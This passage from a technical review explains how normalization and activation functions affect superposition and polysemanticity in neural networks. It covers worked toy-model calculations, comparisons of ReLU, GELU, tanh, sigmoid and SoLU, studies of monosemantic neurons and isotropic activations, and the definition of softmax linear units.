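Softmax has the same form as divisive normalization, with exp(Dᵢ) in place of Dᵢⁿ and no constant σ. Layer norm also divides by a quantity computed from the whole layer, but first subtracts the mean. The table shows the outputs of all three for the same drives, then after doubling them, and then after adding 10 to each. Divisive normalization again uses n = 2 and σ = 1.

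| Drives | Divisive normalization | Softmax | Layer norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | (0.89, 0.06, 0) | (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) | (1.37, −0.39, −0.98) |
| (8, 2, 0) | (0.93, 0.06, 0) | (0.997, 0.002, 0.000) | (1.37, −0.39, −0.98) |
| (14, 11, 10) | (0.47, 0.29, 0.24) | (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) | (1.37, −0.39, −0.98) |

In divisive normalization, the ratio between two responses depends on the ratio between their drives, so doubling both drives leaves the first response at 16 times the second. In softmax, it depends on the difference between the drives, so the same doubling raises the ratio from about 20 to about 400. SoLU multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share, so neurons compete more strongly when pre-activations are large.

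Layer norm does not sharpen the differences between neurons. The gap between the first and second neurons is three times the gap between the second and third, both before and after layer norm. Subtracting the mean also produces negative outputs, whereas firing rates cannot be negative.

Neither softmax nor layer norm accounts for how much features overlap. In a softmax, neurons for French and football suppress each other just as strongly as two equally active neurons that detect nearly the same thing. In LCA, only the neurons with similar features would inhibit each other.

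### Normalization layers modelled on the cortex

Engineers have built similar operations into image networks. In two early layers, the image classifier AlexNet divides each unit's response by a measure of activity in five units at the same position, including the unit itself. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) reports that retraining AlexNet without this step lowered accuracy only from 57.0% to 55.71%, but also made the network a worse match for recordings of texture responses in V2, the next visual area. This compares selectivity for texture with and without normalization, but does not measure how many unrelated things activate a unit.

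Other work had different goals. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016) found that normalizing local contrast preserved more information about the image and improved recognition. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) used a version of divisive normalization whose denominator includes both neighbouring positions and other channels, each of which detects a different feature. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applied normalization to AlexNet units after training, so it could not have changed what those units had learned.

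Researchers have measured the selectivity of single units in such networks. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared the classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 with 674 neurons from a high-level visual area of the brain. Individual network units were highly selective across images, partly because some were almost never active. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) measured how selectively units in AlexNet and VGG-19 responded to object categories, and found that deleting selective units in one layer improved classification. Neither comparison shows whether normalization made units more selective, since the networks also differ in other ways.

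### Mixed selectivity

Inhibition in the brain does not imply that each neuron has one meaning. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* lists evidence for normalization in vision, working memory and decision-making, and describes its main function as keeping responses within a usable range. The prefrontal cortex supports both working memory and decision-making, yet *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) describes neurons there that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task.

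Such mixtures can be useful. Suppose an animal must choose left for red and right for green under one rule, and the reverse under another. If the colour c and the rule r are each coded as 1 or −1, the correct side is their product, c · r. No weighted sum of c and r equals this product, so a linear readout can't recover the decision from neurons that each represent only colour or only the rule, or from neurons that respond to c + r. A neuron that responds to c · r provides the answer directly. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that linear mixed selectivity, such as a response to c + r, is rare in recordings.

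The extent of nonlinear mixing is less clear. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited mixing in two areas involved in cognitive tasks, with more in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity in monkeys comparing numbers, and others that responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision.

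Mixed selectivity also differs slightly from polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to red only under one rule, its response depends on two variables but could be described as a single feature, "red under this rule". A neuron that responds whenever either red or the rule is present has two separate meanings.

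## Toy models that reconstruct sparse inputs

Toy models avoid the problem that nobody knows the true features of a trained language model. Researchers invent the features, generate data from them, and train a network small enough to inspect every weight. The best-known example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.), which lists changing the activation function among the promising ways to control superposition.

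### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is absent, with strength 0, with probability S, which is called its sparsity. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and the network then tries to recover the input:

x′ = f(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The network reconstructs the feature by taking the dot product of h with that direction, adding a bias from b and applying the activation function f. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the directions. With ReLU, they are about 1 for features the network represents and about 0 for features it leaves out. The off-diagonal entries measure how much the directions overlap.

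Training minimises a weighted squared error, averaged over inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ reflects the fact that some features matter more to a task than others.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without an activation function, the network always represented the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. With ReLU on the output, it did the same when every feature was always present. As features became rarer, it represented more than five, at first by placing pairs of less important features in opposite directions.

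### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, shows why ReLU makes such a difference. Each feature is present independently with probability p = 1 − S.

One option is to put the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The hidden value is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, the outputs are (0.8, 0), which is exactly right. If the second is also present, at strength 0.3, the outputs are (0.5, 0), so both are wrong by 0.3. In general, both errors equal the weaker of the two strengths. The average square of the weaker strength is 1/6, and both features are present with probability p², so the expected cost is

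p² · 2 · 1/6 = p²/3

The alternative is to give the first feature the whole dimension and always output the mean of the second, which is p/2. The first feature then costs nothing, and the second costs its variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is cheaper when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7

Without ReLU, the outputs for opposite directions are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. These differ from the inputs by x₂ and x₁, so each feature causes an error whenever it is present, even by itself. The expected loss is 2p/3, which is always more than the loss from storing only one feature.

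| Probability p | Sharing with ReLU | Storing one feature | Sharing without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 0.0667 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |

Even with W = (0.71, −0.71) and the best biases, the linear version's reconstruction error only falls to p/3 − p²/4, the same as when it stores one feature. ReLU sets negative interference to zero, leaving errors only when the features occur together. For features present in 1% of inputs, storing both with ReLU gives about 100 times less error than storing only one.

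The threshold of 4/7 depends on how the features are distributed, what the network outputs for a dropped feature, and how important each feature is. For features that are either 0 or 1, Shi and colleagues find that sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p is below 1/2, if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. They note that outputting the mean is a better baseline, which lowers the threshold to 1/3. In the original case, if the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a loss of 1.1p²/6 and dropping the second feature gives a loss of a tenth of its variance, so sharing is better only when p is below 0.16.

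Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, training ten networks for each combination. The resulting phase diagram has fairly sharp boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension and giving the second feature its own dimension. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases and found another solution, in which both weights are about 0.71 with the same sign. It appears when both features are common and important. Both outputs are then (x₁ + x₂)/2, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Storing only one feature gives a higher loss of p/3, because the network has no bias with which to output the mean of the other.

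The same trade-off appears in much larger versions. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. Narrow networks left some features out, even though all were statistically identical, while wide networks represented every one. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The reconstruction error from omitted features grows in proportion to the number of features present at once, and the error from represented features grows roughly with the square of that number, matching the p and p² terms in the small case.

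### Other ways to make sharing pay

Odd powers such as x³ can also reduce interference, without clipping any values. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analysed the same network with these activation functions and with feature strengths that are negative as often as positive. They proved that a linear network lowers the loss at most in proportion to p · m, which is no better than a network without superposition. With cubing, the reduction can grow as p · m³, provided that there are more than m³ features and each is present in fewer than about one in m³ inputs.

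Cubing works because it shrinks small numbers far more than large ones. If two directions overlap by 0.1, a feature at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the other feature's output, and cubing reduces this to 0.001 while leaving the 1 unchanged. Cubing doesn't help in a single dimension, where opposite directions overlap by −1 and the cube of −1 is still −1, but overlaps can be small when there are many dimensions. This may help explain the extra overlap that Hollard and colleagues found in small image models with superlinear functions.

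Correlated features can share dimensions without any nonlinearity. If two features always have the same strength, a single dimension with W = (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs both exactly. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied weaker correlations by training networks to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the other. This effect was strongest in networks with few dimensions or a penalty on large weights. ReLU still helped by removing false positives. The account of ReLU as a filter for unwanted interference therefore fits rare, independent features best.

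A filter is also needed because the loss penalises false signals for absent features. If the loss counted only the features that are present, sharing without an activation function would give a loss of 2p²/3 in the two-feature case, while representing only one feature and always outputting 1/2 for the other would give p/12. Sharing would give the lower loss for p below 1/8. False signals can harm real networks because later layers use them, but how heavily training penalises them varies with the task.

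### Six activation functions compared

In another comment on the original paper, Kshitij Sachan, then an intern at Redwood Research, reported that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. Lad and Kostolansky (2023) later explored this in more detail in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a blog post for a deep learning course at MIT. They compared ReLU, GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh and SoLU in models that compressed 10 features into five dimensions, two features into one dimension, and 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions.

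In the two-feature case, suppose that only the first feature is present, at strength 0.5, and that W = (1, −1) with no bias. The pre-activations are 0.5 and −0.5, and the correct outputs are 0.5 and 0.

| Activation function | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| SiLU | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Tanh | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Sigmoid | 0.62 | 0.38 |
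| SoLU | 0.37 | −0.13 |

These numbers show which functions easily remove negative interference, but not which function allows the most sharing, because training can change the weights and biases.

**Tanh** produced almost no superposition. The networks kept the most important features at every level of sparsity, much as they would without an activation function. Lad and Kostolansky point out that the feature strengths to be reconstructed lie between 0 and 1, so the negative half of tanh's range is of no use. ReLU turns interference of −0.5 into 0, but tanh turns it into −0.46, so a feature that occurs alone still causes error in the other feature's output. With weights of 1 and −1 and rare features, storing both features gives a loss of about 0.50p, against 0.34p for storing only one. Tanh also has the opposite effect to cubing, since it leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses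 large ones.

They did see a slight difference from the linear network when the two features were about equally important. This is expected, because in the linear network, sharing with shorter weights then gives exactly the same loss as storing one feature, so even a slight curvature can make one better than the other. With tanh and rare features, sharing with shorter weights gives about 1% lower loss.

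GELU and SiLU let some negative interference through, and features shared dimensions less often with them than with ReLU. In the experiment with two features, ReLU networks almost always shared the dimension once each feature was present in fewer than 10% of inputs, whereas many GELU and SiLU networks still used the dimension for only one feature.

With **sigmoid**, the model put all features in superposition as soon as any sparsity was present. A negative bias and longer weights remove the false output of 0.38 that the table gives for sigmoid. If the squared length of each direction is 8 and the bias is −4, the pre-activations become 0 and −8, and the outputs are 0.50 and 0.0003. So sigmoid can suppress negative interference almost as well as ReLU, even though it has no sharp threshold.

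**SoLU**, which is meant to discourage superposition, also produced it at every level of sparsity. Lad and Kostolansky suggest that competition between outputs does not suit the task, because the model may have to reconstruct several independent features at once. With 200 outputs, reconstructing one feature at its full strength of 1 requires a pre-activation of just over 4 when all the other pre-activations are zero. If ten features reach that pre-activation together, each output falls to about 0.3.

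In the experiment with 200 features, Lad and Kostolansky report that sigmoid and SoLU packed nearly 20 features into each dimension, but 200 features in 20 dimensions make at most 10 per dimension. The measure probably inflated the count. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of represented features by summing the squared lengths of all the feature directions, which works if each represented feature has a length of about 1. With sigmoid, the feature in the example above would count as eight features, and with SoLU, one that needs a pre-activation of 4 would count as about four. The plot is therefore poor evidence that these functions cause more superposition than ReLU.

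### Two forum surveys

One person later tried more than twenty activation functions in this kind of model and posted the results as two short surveys on the forum LessWrong. One survey reused Anthropic's code for the original paper, and the other reused code from Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks change during training. The author presented both as a personal exercise without prior hypotheses and called several results confusing. The table compares the surveys' findings with those of Lad and Kostolansky.

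| Function | Lad and Kostolansky | Survey with Anthropic's code | Survey with Timaeus's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Almost no superposition | Very little | Little, apart from opposite pairs |
| Sigmoid | Superposition at any sparsity above zero | Very heavy, mostly for unimportant features | Little, apart from opposite pairs |
| SoLU | Superposition at every sparsity | More than ReLU at first, less once features are rare | Among the most of any function |
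| GELU | Less than ReLU | Less than ReLU for rare features | Slightly less than ReLU, and later in training |
| Squared ReLU | Not tested | About as much as ReLU | Little |

Only the results for tanh and GELU are reasonably consistent, and those for GELU agree only partly, because both surveys also list it among the functions with the most superposition. The sigmoid results contradict each other. Differences between the models, the author's first explanation, do not account for the disagreement, because Lad and Kostolansky used the same kind of autoencoder as the survey that found little superposition. The author also suspected a bug or a rounding error in the survey that used Anthropic's code.

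One survey supports the idea that SoLU reduces superposition among rare features, and the other supports the opposite. The author suggested that the missing layer norm might be responsible, since the language models built with SoLU included one. Neither survey tested this, and because both lacked a layer norm, its absence cannot explain why their results differ.

Comparing overlaps across activation functions is also difficult. For sigmoid, large entries in WᵀW may simply reflect the long weight vectors it needs, and the function may suppress most of the resulting interference before it reaches the output. Training also adds noise. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions hard to optimise, and had to train each one several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Shi and colleagues note that the phase diagrams show the solutions that training reached, which are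 not necessarily the best available.

The surveys also reported that the loss differed little between functions, and that more superposition lowered it by a factor of ten at most. The author took this as a sign that a network's superposition could be reduced somewhat with little increase in loss. But comparing functions mixes the effect of superposition with how accurately each function can output numbers between 0 and 1. In the worked case, which keeps the function fixed, removing sharing would raise the loss about 100-fold when features appear in 1% of inputs.

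### The hidden layer has no special axes

In all these experiments, the activation function acts on the output, whereas the compression happens in the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that this hidden layer, like a transformer's residual stream, has no privileged basis. Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves the outputs unchanged, because

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

Lad and Kostolansky plotted how the 10 features were spread over the five hidden dimensions, which they call neurons. They described GELU and SiLU as mapping at most two features to each neuron. The overlaps between features in WᵀW are real properties of the trained network, but rotating the hidden space can change the number of features per hidden dimension without affecting anything else.

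The activation function acts on each output separately, but the loss assigns each output one feature in advance, whichever function the researchers choose. These experiments can therefore measure how many features share a space, but not whether an activation function gives hidden neurons a single meaning. Lad and Kostolansky's suggestion that GELU and SiLU may be more interpretable choices for larger models does not follow from these experiments, because transformers apply those functions in the hidden layers of their MLP blocks. Testing the suggestion requires a toy model with a nonlinear hidden layer.

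## Toy models whose hidden neurons compute

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models in which the activation function acts on the hidden neurons and the task cannot be done without it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the main task of this kind is to output the absolute value of every feature. A feature's strength now lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes

h = ReLU(W₁x) and y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

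An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −0.7, the two neurons output 0 and 0.7, which add up to 0.7. Rotating the hidden layer would change the outputs, unlike in the reconstruction model, so it makes sense to count how many features each neuron responds to.

With 100 features and 40 neurons, the exact solution covers only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron responded to one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, though those for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and small weights for others, so they would look monosemantic only at their strongest activations, as in language models.

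In one recurring arrangement, a neuron serves two features unequally. Suppose its input weights are 2 for feature A and 0.5 for feature B, and its output weights are 0.5 for A and 2 for B. If only B is present, at strength 1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, and the outputs are 1 for B and a false 0.25 for A. If only A is present, also at strength 1, the activation is 2, and the outputs are 1 for A and a false 4 for B. A second neuron that detects A can remove this false signal by subtracting 4 or more from B's output, because the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The only remaining error for features that occur alone is 0.25, whereas equal weights would give a false signal of 1 in both directions.

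### When sharing neurons is optimal

Squaring makes it possible to calculate the best solution exactly. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues set a network the task of computing a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each hidden neuron squares its pre-activation, and the network adds up the results and a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error with the best bias is

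(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights from feature i to the neurons. The kurtosis k is the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally strong. The left-hand sum is the loss from giving features the wrong weight, and the right-hand sum is the loss from overlap.

Take two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron serves only one feature, the loss is k − 1. If it gives both a weight of a, its output is

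a²(x₁ + x₂)² = a²(x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂)

The unwanted term 2x₁x₂ is zero unless both features are present. The best choice is a² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing is better exactly when k is greater than 3. If a feature is present with probability p and its strength, when present, is uniformly distributed around zero, then k = 9/(5p), so sharing is better when p is below 0.6.

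The general solution uses a quantity called capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and two features that share one neuron equally have 1/2 each. The capacities add up to at most the number of neurons. When k is 3 or less, the most important features get a whole dimension each and the rest get nothing. When k is greater than 3, features in a middle range of importance share dimensions. The most important feature in this range can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important one.

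| Probability that a feature is present | Kurtosis | Width of the shared range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | a factor of 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 18 | a factor of 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 180 | a factor of 89.5 |

Networks trained with ReLU and GELU behaved similarly. Both switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to fully representing it when features were common, and showed gradual sharing when features were rare. But Scherlis and colleagues changed the function in the task along with the activation function in the network, so the results are not a comparison of activation functions on a fixed task.

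Another limitation of the exact solution is that a feature with a capacity of 1 may still be spread over several neurons. The squared network's output is the squared length of the pre-activation vector plus a constant, so rotating that vector does not change the output. Squaring favoured aligned neurons in the earlier argument because the next layer could read each neuron separately, but here the next layer has to add them all with equal weight. Capacity measures superposition, and the paper sets aside polysemanticity caused by rotation.

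### A disputed case of shared computation

Later work shows how hard it is to tell whether a trained network shares neurons between computations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a network with 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons that has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature. A residual connection passes the input around the neurons, so the neurons only need to compute the ReLU terms. The network had a lower loss than it could have reached by computing 50 of the ReLUs and ignoring the rest, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

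Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, instead attributed the network's advantage to the residual connection, which mixed the features slightly. This had the same effect as adding small amounts of other features to each target. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) confirmed that, without the residual connection, a network trained on squared error ignores half the features. It then replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. For example, a network that is perfect on half the features and wrong by 0.5 on the rest has a lower average squared error than one that is wrong by 0.4 on all of them (0.125 against 0.16), but a higher average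 fourth power (0.031 against 0.026). The fourth-power loss therefore favours the network that shares neurons over the one that ignores features. This means the number of meanings per neuron depends on the loss as well as on the activation function.

### Equally good networks with different neurons

Networks trained on the same task, with the same loss and activation function, can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) demonstrates this most clearly. The experiments used 512 features, each present in 1 of 64 inputs, so about eight were present at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, which were the network's input. The network had one hidden layer, usually with ReLU, and a linear output.

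They used three tasks. A **feature decoder** had to recover the strengths of all 512 features. A **re-projector** had to output a different random compression of the same features into 64 numbers. An **absolute-value calculator** received the compressed difference between two sets of features and had to output the absolute value of each feature's difference.

Since the features are known, each neuron's selectivity can be calculated by presenting every feature alone at strength 1. Selectivity, r, is the neuron's largest response divided by the sum of its positive responses. For example, responses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give r = 0.6, and a neuron that responds to only one feature has r = 1. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if r was above 0.999.

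Feature decoders with 1,024 neurons all reached the same loss, but higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, led to many more monosemantic neurons. With the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. With low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the authors could not work out how those networks solved the task.

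The number of monosemantic neurons changed little once the loss levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the networks had settled in separate minima, with no path of equal loss between them. Spare neurons allow several solutions with the same loss, and the course of training determines which one the network reaches.

### Starting with a negative bias

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to steer training by starting all biases near −1. No neuron is active at that point, so the network cannot learn. To fix this, they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. Feature decoders then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

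A rough calculation shows why a negative bias helps. Suppose each compressed feature has length 1. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√64 = 0.125. A neuron whose weights point exactly along one feature also responds weakly to about half of the others, which gives r ≈ 0.04. With a bias of −0.5, the same neuron outputs 0.5 for its own feature and usually zero for any other feature alone, so r = 1.

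The weights are identical in the two cases. A bias of −0.5 turns ReLU into max(0, x − 0.5), so the change could also be described as a new activation function with a higher threshold. The measure also misses that several other features together can push a neuron with r = 1 above its threshold.

The trained neurons fit this account. When a single monosemantic neuron represented a feature, it activated only when the feature's strength reached about 0.4, since weaker signals were probably interference. When features were a quarter as common, there was less interference and the threshold fell to about 0.3. A second neuron for the same feature let the network estimate high strengths more accurately.

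Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the most monosemantic networks. The networks with 32, 64 and 128 inputs had 33, 65 and 130 of them, respectively. Together, these neurons slightly raised each output in proportion to its feature's apparent strength. This linear estimate needs only about as many neurons as there are inputs, so the network gains nothing by computing it with a separate neuron for each feature.

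### Changing the width, task and activation function

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. The cost of steering training towards them depended on the width:

| Hidden neurons, for 512 features | Effect of a negative starting bias on the loss |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No detectable difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Slightly lower |

Jermyn and colleagues conclude that feature decoders can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even with fewer neurons than features. Their results support this for the narrowest layers but not for those with 256 or 384 neurons. They also tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing random connections, as the commenter on LessWrong had proposed for language models. This raised the loss so much that dense layers did better with the same amount of computation.

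Monosemantic neurons also required features to be rare. These neurons became less common once about 16 features were present at a time, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of inputs.

The re-projector gave similar results, but the absolute-value calculator did not. In the calculator, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, and producing them reliably required both a negative starting bias and either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases. This is probably because the task takes longer to learn, and the biases had otherwise shrunk too far by the time the network learned it.

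A penalty on the sum of activations also made feature decoders more monosemantic, but the best network trained this way had a slightly higher loss than one with a negative starting bias. Any sufficiently negative starting bias worked with ReLU, but with GELU it had to be close to −1. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU but stopped without a clear result because the networks behaved so differently.

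Bagiński and colleagues, whose informal argument for superlinear functions appeared earlier, looked for features spread over many weakly active neurons in a small one-layer SoLU language model and found no compelling evidence of them. They wrote the report during a hackathon and warned that they had not checked the results carefully. They also had no model with another activation function for comparison, so little can be concluded about the effect of superlinearity.

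### Polysemantic neurons by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) traced how incidental polysemanticity arises even when a network has more neurons than it needs. Their network reconstructs its input like the models in the previous section, with ReLU only on the output, but adds a penalty on the sum of absolute hidden activations. The penalty gives the hidden layer special axes even though the layer has no activation function.

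*Incidental polysemanticity*, the authors' longer account of the work, explains how each feature ends up on one neuron. Let w be the vector of weights from a feature to the hidden neurons. Leaving out constant factors, reconstruction makes each weight grow at a rate of (1 − ‖w‖²) times its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if its size is above

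λ / (1 − ‖w‖²)

With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.02 when ‖w‖² is 0.5 and 0.1 when ‖w‖² is 0.9. As the feature becomes better represented, the threshold rises and eliminates one weight after another until only one neuron is left, usually the one with the largest weight at random initialization.

In a model with m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false signal for the other, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false signals are negative and the output ReLU removes them, so both features stay. Half of the pairs that start on the same neuron have opposite signs, so n features should lead to about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

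Experiments matched this estimate fairly well. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, it gives 64 polysemantic neurons, and reducing that to one would take about 65,000 neurons. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy. The authors suggest splitting a polysemantic neuron into two copies with half the output weight each, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. Shi and colleagues note that noise, like the penalty, can preserve the original collisions.

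A commenter objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which only one feature is ever present at a time. If features could occur together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might undo the sharing. The authors agreed that this needed testing but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The two-feature case in the previous section partly supports this reply, because when features are rare there, sharing does so little harm that training only weakly favors separating them.

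The harmless collisions rely on one feature making the neuron positive and the other making it negative. A hidden ReLU neuron cannot be negative, so two features could not share it in this way, but they could share a SwiGLU neuron. The experiments did not test this effect of the activation function.

### Removing the special axes

If elementwise activation functions cause features to align with neurons, the alignment should disappear when the function treats all directions equally. George Bird of the University of Manchester tested this with a version of tanh that changes only the length of the activation vector:

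f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

For the vector (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, this gives (0.58, 0.77), which points in the same direction. Ordinary tanh gives (0.83, 0.92), which lies closer to the diagonal. Rotating the input of Bird's function rotates its output in the same way. The next weight matrix can therefore undo any rotation, as it could if there were no activation function, although the layer is still nonlinear.

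In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) had first moved the special directions instead of removing them. He trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, applying tanh along a set of directions that mostly differed from the neuron axes. In one network, the layer had 24 neurons and 48 such directions. He counted how many activation vectors fell inside a narrow cone as it turned through the planes between these directions. After training, the vectors clustered along the tanh directions or midway between them, not along the neuron axes.

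*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compared ordinary tanh with the rotation-symmetric version in otherwise identical networks. Each had a layer of 18 neurons and learned to reconstruct small photographs. During training, the activation vectors in the ordinary tanh networks gathered into narrow beams along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them, while those in the symmetric networks stayed spread out more smoothly. Deeper symmetric networks formed clusters, but generally not along the axes. The same contrast appeared between leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and its symmetric version.

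Bird measured the layer before any activation function had acted on it, so the vectors were aligned with the axes because of the weights the network had learned, not because the function had directly moved them. This is good evidence that an elementwise function can cause alignment, but the networks were small and most of the evidence is density plots. Some symmetric networks also had faint concentrations along the axes, which Bird attributes to the way the plots combine many planes.

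This kind of alignment is not enough to make neurons monosemantic. A beam along the diagonal between two axes activates both neurons, and even a beam along one axis may contain images with nothing in common. Preliminary results suggested that the networks with beams reconstructed images less accurately.

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, showed that when a weight matrix lies between two rotation-symmetric activation functions, one can rotate the layers on both sides until each neuron connects to exactly one neuron in the next layer. The network still computes the same function, so its original neurons were an arbitrary choice of axes.

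Evidence from image classifiers suggests that the neuron axes also matter for accuracy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid them. The networks that matched the axes classified images more accurately, whichever layer the researchers chose. However, forcing a network away from a known good solution might lower accuracy for other reasons too.

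Alignment may also have causes other than activation functions. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, measured how well small subsets of a network's neurons predicted a person's brain scans. In some vision transformers, the original neurons predicted the scans better than random rotations of them did, even though the layer outputs had no activation function. With the architecture held fixed, the size of the effect varied with the training method. The leading explanation for such special axes is that common optimizers keep separate running statistics for each weight, which makes them treat the neuron axes differently from other directions. Bird avoided this by using plain gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes.

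## Softmax linear units: the function and the blinded ratings

Toy models can't show whether an activation function makes neurons easier to interpret in a network that does useful work. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. They trained each size of model twice, once with a standard activation function and once with the softmax linear unit (SoLU). Some of the researchers then judged neurons from both versions without knowing which one each neuron came from.

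### From GELU to SoLU

SoLU starts from the approximation of GELU as x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a softmax over two numbers, one of which is always zero:

sigmoid(z) = eᶻ / (eᶻ + e⁰)

A GELU neuron therefore behaves as if it were competing with a single rival whose value never changes. Hendrycks and Gimpel loosely describe GELU as scaling an input by how much greater it is than other inputs. But these "other inputs" are a fixed normal distribution, not the other neurons in the layer. Elhage and colleagues replaced the fixed rival with the actual layer and dropped the factor 1.7:

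SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

For the pre-activations (3, −1, 1) from the opening section, GELU gives (3.00, −0.16, 0.84) and SoLU gives (2.60, −0.02, 0.12). If the third pre-activation rises to 3, the first neuron's SoLU output falls from 2.60 to 1.49, while its GELU output stays at 3.00.

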